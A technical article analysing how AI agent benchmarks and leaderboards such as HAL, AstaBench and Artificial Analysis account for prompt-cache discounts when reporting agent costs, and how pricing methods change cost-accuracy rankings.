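### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

HAL grew out of the view that accuracy alone is a poor guide to an agent. *About HAL*, the project's description of itself, raises the case of an agent that is 1 percent more accurate but ten times as expensive. It refers readers to *AI Agents That Matter*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers that argued for comparing agents at controlled cost. One reason to control for cost is that spending more can raise accuracy. For example, Bragg and colleagues describe running an agent repeatedly on the same problem and taking the majority answer. They surveyed ten other suites of agent benchmarks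 in 2025 and found that only three, including HAL, took cost into account.

Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, covering programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The total cost was about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. Their software recorded token counts with Weave and passed model calls through LiteLLM, two tools with a history of cost-tracking problems. They found serious bugs in Weave and helped fix them, but one took months to resolve.

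They calculated costs using token prices from 24 September 2025. Their price table has one input price and one output price for each model, and none for cached text. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, compared with $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In an appendix on limitations, they say that SWE-Agent, one of their two harnesses for a set of 50 programming tasks, uses caching, but that their calculations ignore cache hits and charge full token prices. The public leaderboard for those tasks, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, still had the same warning in March 2026. The appendix mentions only SWE-Agent, but the other agents' costs also seem to exclude caching discounts, since the price table has no cached prices.

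The effect on SWE-Agent's costs could be large. With Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-Agent cost an average of $1,351 for the 50 tasks, or $27 per task. If its runs had the same proportions as run A and cached equally well, Anthropic would have charged about $240 in total. The true figure depends on SWE-Agent's cache share, which the leaderboard doesn't give.

That $1,351 is the average cost of two evaluations of the same agent on the same tasks, which cost about $913 and about $1,790. The home page of Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* shows this average next to the 68 percent accuracy from the higher-scoring evaluation. The average accuracy was 61 percent.

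Flat pricing affects providers differently. OpenAI caches prompts automatically, so runs with its models probably received some discount whatever the harness did. Anthropic caches only on request, so flat pricing matches what it charged if the harness never requested caching. HAL's costs may therefore be too high for GPT-5 but correct for Claude in a harness that doesn't request caching, and too high for both in one that does.

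Kapoor and colleagues planned to add cache-aware costs for SWE-Agent in HAL's next update. But by November 2026, Princeton University had stopped adding new models to HAL so it could focus on measuring how reliable agents are.

Readers can make a rough correction because the leaderboard lets them change the token prices. For a Claude model with a 90 percent cache share, they could enter 21.5 percent of the normal input price (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.215), but they would have to guess the cache share. HAL also publishes logs of every model call, so outsiders could calculate costs with caching included if the logs include the number of cached tokens.

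### Claude Opus 4.1 on two frontiers

For each benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues drew one frontier of accuracy against dollars and another of accuracy against tokens. They tested Claude Opus 4.1 on eight of the nine benchmarks and left out the ninth because they estimated that running it would cost about $20,000. The model was on the token frontier in three benchmarks but on the dollar frontier in only one, CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research.

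Opus 4.1 was thus accurate for the number of tokens it used, but each token was expensive. GPT-5's input tokens cost a twelfth as much, and its output tokens less than a seventh. Across the nine benchmarks, the most expensive model was on the dollar frontier once, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it seven times.

This difference between the two frontiers comes from list prices, not from caching. Token counts can't show the effect of caching either, because a token counts once whether the provider read it from the cache or processed it afresh. They do stay valid when prices change, though. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80 percent since its release.

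HAL's frontier is also stricter than the definition used so far, because an agent must do better than every mixture of two other agents as well. The next table lists every agent on *SWE-bench Verified Mini* that meets the earlier definition and solved at least one task. Costs are for all 50 tasks, and "high", "medium" and "low" are settings for how much the model reasons.

| Model | Accuracy | Cost | On HAL's frontier? |
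|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24% | $4.72 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (high) | 44% | $65.31 | Yes |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 46% | $162.93 | No |
| o4-mini (high) | 50% | $248.46 | No |
| o4-mini (low) | 54% | $259.20 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (high) | 72% | $463.90 | Yes |

GPT-5 misses HAL's frontier because splitting the tasks between two other agents would solve more of them for the same $163. If a user sent about three quarters of the tasks to the Haiku agent and the rest to the Sonnet agent, they would solve about 51 percent on average, compared with GPT-5's 46 percent. Opus 4.1's place on the frontier in only one of eight benchmarks is therefore somewhat weaker evidence against it than it sounds.

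Caching could move these points by different amounts. The Sonnet and Gemini agents in the table used SWE-Agent, whose cache discount HAL leaves out. The Haiku agent used HAL's own general-purpose harness.

### AstaBench

AstaBench contains more than 2,400 problems from scientific work, such as finding papers, running experiments and analyzing data. Bragg and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, tested 57 agents on it. They built the tasks on Inspect, UK AISI's testing program, which logged each model's token use but not its cost, so a second program, agent-eval, calculates the dollar cost from the logs.

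The prices come from a frozen copy of LiteLLM's price list, so a price change between two evaluations doesn't affect the comparison. When the maintainers update the copy, they recalculate all earlier results with the new prices. They can do this because the logs hold token counts rather than dollar amounts. For custom models missing from the list, they use the rates that Together AI, a host of open models, charges for a model of the same size.

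AstaBench's cost calculation includes the cache discount for agents that use caching. Bragg and colleagues explain that developers increasingly rely on caching to save money, and that providers such as OpenAI apply the discount automatically. Each agent's discount is based on the caching in its own runs, so an agent whose harness changes the start of every prompt will look expensive, as it would on a customer's bill.

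AstaBench's cost calculation excludes discounts for slower service, whether from batch processing or from special service tiers such as flex. A developer who ran run A on Claude Opus 5 in batches with perfect caching would pay $1.36. AstaBench's method would give $2.59 or $2.72, depending on whether it includes the write premium, which is the same result as for a developer who paid standard prices.

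On AstaBench, models with a low price per token sometimes made agents more expensive to run, even after allowing for cache discounts. Gemini Flash and Llama Scout cost 3 to 25 times less per token than o3 or Claude Sonnet. But in ReAct, a simple general-purpose harness, the cheaper models often took more steps or got stuck in loops, so the agent could cost twice as much while also scoring lower.

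A cheap model could also be good value. ReAct with GPT-5 mini scored 32 percent at $0.04 per problem, while the best agent scored 53 percent at more than ten times the cost.

### How Artificial Analysis calculates cost

Artificial Analysis gives every major model the same set of tests and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. On 16 June 2026 it began reporting cached input tokens and their effect on cost, and it added a cost per task. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.78 per task, GPT-5.5 cost $0.99 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04, each at a high reasoning setting.

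Pricing cached tokens at their discounted rates helped V4 Pro more than Opus 4.8. In June, V4 Pro's cache reads cost 0.8 percent of its ordinary input price, compared with 10 percent for Opus. With 90 percent of the input coming from the cache, charging all input at the ordinary price would overstate Opus's input cost about fivefold and V4 Pro's about ninefold.

According to its *Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis multiplies the numbers of input, cached and output tokens by their prices, weights the result by each test's share of the Index, and divides by the number of tasks. It normally uses the model developer's prices, and otherwise the median across hosts. The formula has no separate term for cache writes, although the firm notes that caching costs differ by provider. If tokens written to the cache count as ordinary input, the formula would understate the cost of run A on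 Claude Opus 5 by about 5 percent.

The weighting can greatly change the average cost. The current Index includes 3,000 questions that a model answers without tools and 91 office tasks, each of which can take an agent up to 500 turns. Each set counts for 15 percent of the Index. If a question costs 1 cent and an office task costs $10, the plain average over all 3,091 is about 30 cents, but the average with the two sets weighted equally is about $5. The June announcement described a plain average, and the Index has changed its tests since then, so the June figures may not be comparable with later ones.

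### A typical cache share instead of the measured one

According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis takes token counts from the provider's records of the test, but uses live measurements of each model's typical cache hit rate instead of the rate during the test.

Artificial Analysis takes these measurements from agent sessions with many turns, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. The tasks come from its own coding, office-work and automation tests. The firm runs its speed tests every six hours, sends the same tasks to every provider in each round, and records how much of the input each provider reports as cache reads. It added the multi-turn sessions to the speed tests on 3 November 2026.

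Using a typical rate keeps discounts that arise only from how a test is run out of the published cost. For example, the Index includes GDP.pdf, a test in which the model answers each question about a long document five times. If the provider still has the document in its cache after the first attempt, it can charge the lower price for the document in the other four. A customer who asks only once would not get that discount.

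However, a rate from multi-turn sessions doesn't suit a single question either, because nothing has been cached before the first turn. If Artificial Analysis applies the same rate to all its tests, it gives single questions a discount that normally only long agent runs get.

The hit rate also differs slightly from the cache share used in earlier sections, because Artificial Analysis divides cache reads by "cacheable" input tokens, not by all input tokens. If "cacheable" means text that an earlier prompt already contained, run A has a hit rate of 100 percent but a cache share of 96 percent. Applying the 100 percent to all of run A's input would give a cost of $2.10 instead of $2.72.

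### The blended price

Artificial Analysis also combines each model's prices into one figure to make price lists easier to compare. This blended price assumes seven cached and two ordinary input tokens for every output token, a cache share of 78 percent. Coding agents use far more than nine input tokens per output token. Run A has 118, and the 312 real runs by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had about 74.

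The next table compares the blended price per million tokens with the cost of run A. It assumes perfect caching, the same token counts for every model, and a write premium only for the Claude models.

| Model | Blended price | Run A |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $5.74 | $2.65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $3.85 | $2.72 |
| Grok 4.7 | $1.35 | $1.79 |
| GLM-5.3 | $0.90 | $1.00 |

By blended price, Fable 5.2 is more than six times as expensive as GLM-5.3, but on run A it costs only 2.6 times as much. Its blended price is also nearly 50 percent higher than Opus 5's, yet run A costs slightly less on Fable. Output makes up 70 percent of Fable's blended price but 38 percent of its cost on run A, so the blend gives too much weight to its expensive output and too little to its cheap cache reads. The blended price fits chat or short tasks better than long agent runs.

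### The date of the prices

Artificial Analysis uses current list prices, so a model's published cost can change without a new test. For example, DeepSeek raised its prices for V4 Pro between June and September 2026. With perfect caching, the input for run A would have cost 5.7 cents at the June price and 26.8 cents at the September peak price, almost five times as much.

Flat pricing would have shown only a threefold increase, because it leaves out the much steeper rise in the price of cache reads. HAL uses prices from a fixed date, so a change like this would not appear there until someone updated them. On AstaBench, it would appear for all affected agents at once when the maintainers replaced their copy of the price list.

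### Cache shares recorded by each harness

In Claw-SWE-Bench, Zheng and colleagues calculated costs from the token counts each harness recorded for each model call. The cache share therefore varies with both the harness and the model, as the next table shows. All figures are averages over three evaluations on the same 350 programming tasks.

| Harness | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
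|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 92.0% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Hermes Agent | 94.1% | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| nanobot | 87.7% | 65.1% | 84.2% |
| ZeroClaw | 90.9% | 96.9% | 95.3% |
| GenericAgent | 66.8% | 71.5% | 88.1% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 93.7% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Meta-Harness | 72.2% | 68.3% | 86.6% |

No single typical cache share would fit these results. GenericAgent with GLM 5.1 cost $86 for the 350 tasks. At OpenClaw's cache share of 92 percent instead of GenericAgent's 66.8 percent, the same tokens would have cost about $57, a third less. Using a typical share is less of a problem for Artificial Analysis, which compares models under identical conditions rather than comparing harnesses.

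Zheng and colleagues used the same prices for a given model in every harness, so differences in a model's cost between harnesses come only from token use. Fixed prices also remove the effect of time of day, which matters for DeepSeek. The published totals for V4.1 Flash fit its peak prices, with output at about $1.20 per million tokens. The same work would cost half as much off-peak.

The main results give a total cost for all 21 combinations of harness and model, but only 11 had complete cost estimates for every task. Some of the other ten totals may therefore be too low.

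Comparing costs is harder still when models run in different harnesses. *Frontier3DBench* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models on 145 tasks that involve building 3D objects, scenes and interactive worlds, and also analyzed API costs. The GPT models ran in Codex, the Kimi models in Kimi CLI, and Claude in Claude Code, as did three models without a harness of their own. As Khatri's experience with Codex showed, these programs don't all record cached tokens the same way. A fair cost comparison has to convert their records to one convention first, and part of any remaining difference may come from how well each harness caches.

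Cline's *open sourcing evals for open weight agents* describes Harbor, an evaluation program from the creators of Terminal-Bench, a widely used test of command-line agents. Harbor reports input tokens, cached tokens, output tokens and net price for a set of runs, so anyone who publishes results from it can give the cache share alongside the cost.

### The same run under different methods

The next table applies four of these methods to run A on Claude Opus 5. The last column covers the case where a fault in the harness has turned caching off, so Anthropic charges the ordinary price for all input. The typical cache share is assumed to be 90 percent, and the rest is priced as ordinary input.

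| Method | Caching works perfectly | Caching is off |
|---|---|---|
| Flat pricing, as in HAL | $15.38 | $15.38 |
| The run's own cache share, with the write premium, as in IB² | $2.72 | $15.38 |
| The run's own cache share, without the write premium, as in Claw-SWE-Bench | $2.59 | $15.38 |
| The model's typical cache share, as at Artificial Analysis | $3.43 | $3.43 |
| What Anthropic would charge | $2.72 | $15.38 |

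Flat pricing gives the correct cost when caching is off, but a figure more than five times too high when caching works. Assuming a typical cache share gives a reasonable estimate for a working harness, but doesn't reveal when caching is off. Including the write premium makes much less difference than either of these choices.

Comparing costs from two benchmarks can be misleading, even when the tasks overlap, because the methods differ so much. Claw-SWE-Bench includes the 50 tasks of *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, plus 300 others. On HAL, SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 72 percent of the 50 tasks at $9.28 each. On Claw-SWE-Bench, OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 solved 71 percent of the 350 tasks at $0.97 each. With flat pricing, OpenClaw's runs would cost about $3.54 per task, which would reduce the cost gap from nearly tenfold to less than threefold.

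## Does the cache discount change which agent is the better value?

The cache discount can reverse the cost order of two agents if one reads a much larger share of its input from the cache. Such differences occur in practice, often because caching fails for one combination of agent, model and hosting service. When all the agents cache about equally well, the discount lowers every bill but rarely changes the order. Value also depends on accuracy, and most accuracy differences between neighboring agents on published cost-accuracy frontiers are too small to distinguish from chance.

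### An agent that sends less text but costs more

Agent A is the agent behind run A. Agent B uses the same model, Claude Opus 5, takes the same 50 turns and writes the same amount of output, but its harness keeps every prompt at 20,000 tokens. The first 10,000 tokens stay fixed, while the harness rewrites the other 10,000 every turn, so they never match an earlier prompt. The harness marks only the fixed part for caching, and Anthropic bills the rewritten part as ordinary input.

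| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 0 | 500,000 |
| Cache reads | 2,842,000 | 490,000 |
| Cache writes | 108,000 | 10,000 |
| Total input | 2,950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cache share | 96% | 49% |
| Cost with flat pricing | $15.38 | $5.63 |
| Cost with cache-aware pricing | $2.72 | $3.43 |

Agent A costs 2.7 times as much as agent B under flat pricing, but 21 percent less than B under cache-aware pricing. Agent A sends nearly three times as much text, but almost all of it is billed at a tenth of the normal price, while half of B's input is billed at full price.

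Suppose A solves 60 percent of tasks and B solves 55 percent. With flat pricing, both agents are on the accuracy–cost frontier, and a buyer has to decide whether five percentage points are worth an extra $9.75 per task. With cache-aware pricing, A is both cheaper and more accurate, so B is no longer on the frontier. The ranking by cost per solved task (the cost of a run divided by the share of tasks solved) also reverses, from $25.63 for A and $10.23 for B with flat pricing to $4.54 for A and $6.24 for B with cache-aware pricing.

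The result depends on the provider's read rate r. Both agents write the same output, so only the input matters. Measured in ordinary input tokens, with a write rate of 1.25, A's input costs 2,842,000r + 135,000 and B's costs 490,000r + 512,500. A is cheaper when

2,352,000r < 377,500, which gives r < 0.16.

If the provider charges no premium for cache writes, the threshold rises slightly, to 0.17. The next table applies both agents' token counts to four models' list prices, again assuming perfect caching.

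| Model | Read rate | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.5% | $2.65 | $5.20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10% | $2.72 | $3.43 |
| GLM-5.3 | 19% | $1.00 | $0.95 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25% | $1.79 | $1.42 |

Agent A is cheaper on both Claude models, and agent B is cheaper on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.7. The ranking could also reverse over time at a single provider. OpenAI's cache read rate was 0.5 for GPT-4o and 0.1 for GPT-5.2, so B would have been cheaper on the older model and A on the newer one, even if neither agent had changed.

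A's advantage on Opus 5 is also fragile. It disappears if A's cache share falls below about 92 percent and Anthropic bills the rest as cache writes. Two pauses near the end of the run, each longer than the cache lifetime, would be enough to cause this. But B's cost would rise to $4.06 if its harness cached the rewritten text at every turn, because B would pay the write premium for text it never reads back.

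### How large a gap caching can overturn

Caching divides A's cost by 5.7 and B's by 1.6, so A's cost relative to B's falls by a factor of 3.4. Under flat pricing A costs 2.7 times as much as B, so caching makes A the cheaper agent. If A had cost four times as much as B under flat pricing, it would still have been more expensive after the same reductions.

This effect has an upper limit when both agents use the same model at the same prices. The average price of an input token lies between the read rate r and the write rate w, so caching can't reverse the ranking of two agents whose flat-price costs differ by more than a factor of w/r. That factor is 2 for GPT-4o, 12.5 for Claude Opus 5 and 50 for Claude Fable 5.2. Cheaper cache reads raise the limit, which makes it riskier to rank agents by flat cost.

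Two agents rarely come near that limit if caching works for both. Kumar and Pandey recalculated the cost of 600 published coding-agent runs at a read rate of 0.1, assuming nearly perfect caching. Flat pricing overstated the cost by a factor of 5.3 for runs of fewer than 40 turns and 8.0 for runs of more than 130, about 1.5 times as much. It can therefore make an agent that takes many turns look up to about 50 percent too expensive relative to one that takes few. Caching alone is unlikely to change which agent is cheaper if one costs twice as much as the other at flat prices.

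How much flat pricing overstates costs depends heavily on how well caching works. In the same simulation, it overstated costs by a factor of 7.1 on average with nearly perfect caching, 4.0 at 90 percent of that efficiency and 1.45 at 50 percent. If one harness caches almost perfectly and another half as well, the first could be cheaper even when flat pricing makes it look nearly five times as expensive.

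### A cache that fails for one agent

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found a much larger difference in cache share when they had six coding agents improve the same code, which trains a model to predict late flights. All six agents used DeepSeek V4 Flash through Ollama Cloud, a service that hosts open models, and each made three attempts.

| Agent | Cache share | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| pi | 97–98% | $0.08 |
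| OpenClaw (two runs recorded) | 97–98% | $0.09 |
| Codex | 92–96% | $0.15 |
| OpenCode | 64–80% | $0.31 |
| Hermes | 56–89% | $0.60 |
| Claude Code | 2–11% | $1.86 |

Claude Code cost 23 times as much as pi. With pi's cache share, Claude Code's tokens would have cost $0.20 per run. Poor caching therefore accounts for about a factor of nine, and greater token use for the remaining factor of 2.5. At that price, Claude Code would have been cheaper than OpenCode and Hermes were in their actual runs, instead of the most expensive of the six agents.

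Spending more didn't produce a detectably better result. The gap between the best and worst agents' average scores on this model was about as large as the gap between a typical agent's best and worst runs. The dollar figures are projections from Ollama Cloud's price list, because Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka paid for the runs through flat-rate subscriptions.

The caching failure was specific to particular pairings of agent and model, not a general fault of Claude Code or the hosting service. Through the same service, Claude Code read 96 to 97 percent of its input from the cache on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 73 to 84 percent on Nemotron Super. Its caching failed again on DeepSeek V4 Pro, with shares of 4 and 11 percent, while the other five agents reached 83 to 99 percent. Prompt length does not explain the failure. On V4 Flash, Claude Code never read more than 17,024 tokens from the cache, although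 its prompts grew to 164,044, but on V4.1 Flash it read as many as 146,304. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did not find the cause.

They also describe a similar case from an independent report by Lawrence, *The Harness Tax* (2026). Lawrence ran twelve harness configurations with one model through one gateway, and accounting for cached input reversed several cost rankings. Most harnesses read 56 to 85 percent of their input from the cache, but Claude Code read almost none. Lawrence traced this to how the gateway translated Claude Code's requests, which use Anthropic's format. Translation can't fully explain the failure on Ollama Cloud, since Claude Code used the same route successfully with other models.

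These results make it hard to give an agent a single cache share that applies everywhere, and a new software release can change the share too. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research institute imec, compared Claude Code, Codex and pi on 64 programming tasks that imec chose. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, version 2.1.233 of Claude Code read only 30 percent of its input from the cache, while a corrected version read 97 percent. imec ran the model on rented processors, so it paid for time rather than tokens. At Claude Opus 5's token prices, a fall to 30 percent would raise the cost of run A from $2.72 to about $14, making agent A four times as expensive as agent B.

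### A large cost gap that leaves the frontier unchanged

In *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills*, Vo, Doshi and Sheinin (2026) at IBM found that the difference in recorded cache share between two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, depended on which company made the model. They tested both harnesses with three models on two business tasks, including dividing a company's revenue among the software applications that support it. They ran each combination of harness and model 40 times, for 240 runs in total. The last column shows the average share of automatic checks that the runs passed across both tasks and two versions of the instructions.

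| Harness | Model | Recorded cache share | Cost per run | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | $0.68 | 96.2% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.7% | $1.54 | 94.3% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.2% | $0.91 | 94.4% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 45% | $0.75 | 90.0% |
| Codex | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | $9.11 | 93.1% |
| Codex | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | $8.49 | 92.2% |

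Opus cost about six times as much in Codex as in Claude Code, and Sonnet about nine times as much. Caching could explain most of the gap for Opus. If nearly all of the $9.11 Opus cost in Codex was for input billed at the ordinary price, a cache share of 92.7 percent would reduce it to about $1.70, close to the $1.54 Opus cost in Claude Code.

This estimate is rough. The costs come from the harnesses' own records, not from invoices, and a recorded share of zero may mean that a harness failed to report cache reads. That is a particular concern for GPT-5.6 Sol in Claude Code, because OpenAI's models normally cache prompts automatically. Codex also had 38 runs with unrecovered errors, compared with 5 for Claude Code, and repeated attempts can raise the cost. Vo and colleagues warn against concluding from these costs that one harness is inherently cheaper.

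This large gap does not change the best choice. GPT-5.6 Sol in Claude Code is the only combination on the frontier because it costs the least and passes the most checks. Opus in Codex would have to cost less than $0.68 to join the frontier, and good caching would lower its cost only to about $1.70. The gap does matter to a company that has already decided to use a Claude model, because it would pay around $1 or around $9 per run depending on the harness.

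### When harnesses cache equally well

Cost differences between harnesses often have nothing to do with caching. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. They calculated costs for the five models they accessed through a provider's paid service, pricing cached input separately. Nearly all the input came from the cache in every harness.

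The harnesses still differed in cost, by an amount that depended on the model. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost 8 percent more than the cheapest on 45 difficult programming tasks. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive cost three to four times as much as the cheapest. Claude Code cost the most with that model because it sent the longest prompts, about 75,000 tokens per turn compared with 35,000 for OpenCode. Those prompts included 16,600 tokens of system prompt and tool descriptions. Claude Code also took more turns, 88 per task compared with 55.

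Liu and Han tested whether the price of cached text affected the order of the three harnesses. GLM-5.3-Flash had a cache read rate of 0.287, nearly nine times DeepSeek V4 Flash's 0.033. They repriced each model's tokens using the other provider's price list, and the order stayed the same for both models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost 1.86 times as much as mini-SWE-agent at GLM's prices and 2.09 times as much at DeepSeek's.

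All three harnesses had similar cache shares, so a change in the read rate raised or lowered their bills by similar factors.

imec also found similar cache shares once Claude Code had the corrected version, between 94 and 97 percent for all three harnesses on both of its models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, working through the 64 tasks with Codex cost $22.80 in processor time, while Claude Code and pi each cost about $45. Codex sent less than half as much input as Claude Code and finished in about half the time. All three solved 32 or 33 tasks.

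Pan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *HarnessTax* (2026), as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report. Pan's team combined seven models with Claude Code, Codex and pi, and ran each combination three times on every task in samples of 30 from two benchmarks. The choice of harness affected cost far more than success rate. If agents succeed about equally often, the better value depends largely on cost, so errors in the cost calculation matter more.

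*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) found that Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per solved task as pi on 24 programming tasks, with similar success rates. Claude Code sent a fixed prefix 12 to 15 times as long and took two to seven times as many turns. Caching makes a long fixed prefix cheaper, so flat pricing would exaggerate a gap like this one. But at a read rate of 0.1 and a write rate of 1.25, caching can change the cost ratio between two agents by a factor of at most 12.5, so it couldn't reverse a 30-fold gap at flat prices.

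### Comparing different models

The cost order of the models usually stays the same if they all read the same share of their input from the cache. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka priced their 312 coding-agent runs at the rates of Claude Opus 5 and other models. The table shows four models with flat pricing and with 90 percent of the input coming from the cache.

| Model | Flat pricing | 90% cached |
|---|---|---|
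| GLM-5.3 | $2,718 | $807 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $4,026 | $1,009 |
| Kimi K3 | $5,268 | $1,335 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $9,939 | $2,397 |

The cache discount doesn't change the order of the models, but it narrows the gap between the cheapest and most expensive from 3.7-fold to 3.0-fold. GLM-5.3 saves the least because its read rate is 0.19, while the other three have rates of about 0.1.

Even at an equal cache share, the discount can change which model is cheaper if read rates differ more widely. Claude Fable 5.2 charges 60 percent more than Opus 5 for ordinary input and output, but 60 percent less for cache reads. Under flat pricing, run A would cost $24.60 on Fable and $15.38 on Opus 5, but with perfect caching it costs slightly less on Fable. At a cache share of 90 percent, the tokens in the table would cost about $2,800 on Fable, still more than on Opus 5. Fable would become cheaper only at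 a share of about 97 percent. Models with very low cache-read prices therefore benefit most when agents cache almost perfectly.

All these calculations assume that every model would use the same number of tokens, which is unlikely. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured each model's own token use. In it, 12 combinations of model and harness played 480 three-player matches across ten strategy board games. For each game, the paper plots a frontier of playing strength against dollar cost, with cached input priced separately, and another of playing strength against tokens.

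| Model and harness | Games on the dollar frontier | Games on the token frontier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek's harness | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code in OpenCode | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Kimi used few tokens for its playing strength, but in every game some other combination was at least as strong and no more expensive. A buyer who judged efficiency by token counts would often pick the wrong agent. But the arena doesn't isolate the effect of the cache discount. The two frontiers also differ because the models have different prices for ordinary input and output, which could produce much of the difference without any caching.

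### Switching to a cheaper model during a run

Caching has a stronger effect on plans to save money by handing individual turns to a cheaper model. The stronger model's provider already has the conversation in its cache, but the cheaper model has to process all of it from the beginning. Kumar and Pandey conclude that handing over one turn saves money only if

cheaper model's ordinary input price < stronger model's cache-read price.

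Comparing ordinary input prices can be badly misleading. GLM-5.3 costs $1.40 per million tokens of ordinary input and Claude Opus 5 costs $5, so GLM looks 72 percent cheaper. But Opus 5 costs only $0.50 per million tokens for cached text. At turn 50 of run A, Opus 5 costs 7.8 cents with caching, while GLM would cost 15.3 cents, almost twice as much, because all 108,000 tokens would be billed at its full price. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose peak price of $0.30 is below Opus 5's cached price, would cost about 3.3 cents for that turn.

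The condition covers only the repeated text. A cheaper model also saves money on new input and output, so it can be worthwhile on short prompts even if it doesn't meet the condition. In long runs, where repeated text makes up most of the prompt, the condition is a good approximation.

Kumar and Pandey simulated such handovers for turns in which a tool returned a lot of text. They set the cheaper model's input price at 5 percent of the stronger model's and the cache read rate at 10 percent. Handing over every turn with a tool result above 200 tokens cut costs by 14.7 percent. If the cheaper model's input had cost 20 percent of the stronger model's, the handovers would have lost money, even though flat pricing would have given an 80 percent saving on input.

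They also found that three earlier studies of switching between models ignored cache discounts when calculating savings. One of these, *AgentRouter*, reported a 72 percent cost reduction. Its runs had only 4 to 12 steps, so they contained less repeated text than a typical coding run, and flat pricing would distort their costs less. The saving may not carry over to an agent that takes 100 turns.

The condition doesn't apply to an agent that uses the cheaper model throughout. That agent builds up its own cache and pays the cheaper model's read price, which is why run A costs only $1.00 on GLM-5.3. A permanent switch partway through a run can also save money. If run A switched from Opus 5 to GLM-5.3 at turn 41, that turn would cost about 6 cents more than on Opus 5. The switch would have saved money overall by turn 43, and turns 41 to 50 would cost a total of 40 cents instead of 74. This assumes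 that GLM-5.3 needs no extra turns to finish the task.

### Are the differences larger than chance?

A frontier can also change because the accuracy figures are unreliable. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) tested this with results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), whose published costs ignore cache discounts. They recalculated the costs from HAL's logs with separate prices for cache reads and writes, and drew a new frontier for each of seven benchmarks. They then tested whether each step along the frontier to the next more expensive agent raised accuracy by more than chance could explain.

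| Benchmark | Tasks | Steps without a clear gain | Smallest gap the test could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 3 of 4 | 12.5 points |
| USACO | 307 | 0 of 4 | 2.0 points |
| SciCode | 65 | 2 of 2 | 9.2 points |
| CORE-Bench | 45 | 7 of 8 | 13.3 points |
| GAIA | 165 | 7 of 9 | 3.6 points |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 6 of 6 | 12.0 points |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 of 2 | 18.2 points |

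In 27 of the 35 steps, the evidence didn't establish that the more expensive agent was more accurate, in large part because of small benchmarks. The test counts only tasks that one agent solves and the other doesn't. Even if the same agent solves all of these, it needs at least six to pass the test, which is 12.5 percent of a 48-task benchmark. Each agent usually solves some tasks that the other doesn't, so the gap normally has to be larger.

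On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the most accurate agent cost $170.78 for the 48 tasks. Another agent cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 percentage points lower, but the test did not show that it was worse. Srinivasan and Menzies stress that this doesn't prove the two are equally good. They could show that the true difference was probably within 10 points either way for only about 5 percent of the agent pairs on this benchmark.

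The same problem applies to agents A and B, whose five-point difference would need at least 120 tasks to pass such a test, even if A won every task on which they disagreed. Liu and Han estimate that, under more realistic conditions, 445 tasks give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about five points. With fewer tasks, a buyer using flat prices would be unsure whether A's extra $9.75 bought any accuracy. The decision is easier with cache-aware prices, because A is then cheaper and there is no evidence that it is less accurate.

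When accuracy differences are unclear, the choice between agents depends more on cost, so the pricing method still matters. Some of the published costs were far too high. Srinivasan and Menzies compared the published and recalculated costs of 333 runs. The typical run had the same cost either way, but for 5 percent of runs the published cost was at least five times the recalculated one. For 16 runs with OpenAI's o3, the cause was a price that OpenAI had since cut. For two runs with Anthropic's models, HAL seems to have counted cached tokens twice. One of those two had a published cost of $489.29, which is 11.7 times the recalculated cost of $41.76.

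The other run's cost fell from $1,789.67 to $180.13 when recalculated. Its published cost matches the more expensive of the two evaluations of SWE-Agent with Claude Opus 4.1 that HAL averaged to $1,351. Another run of the same configuration, about five hours earlier, had a very different published cost but a similar recalculated one. A leaderboard reader would have seen the agent's cost double within hours, mainly because of an accounting error.

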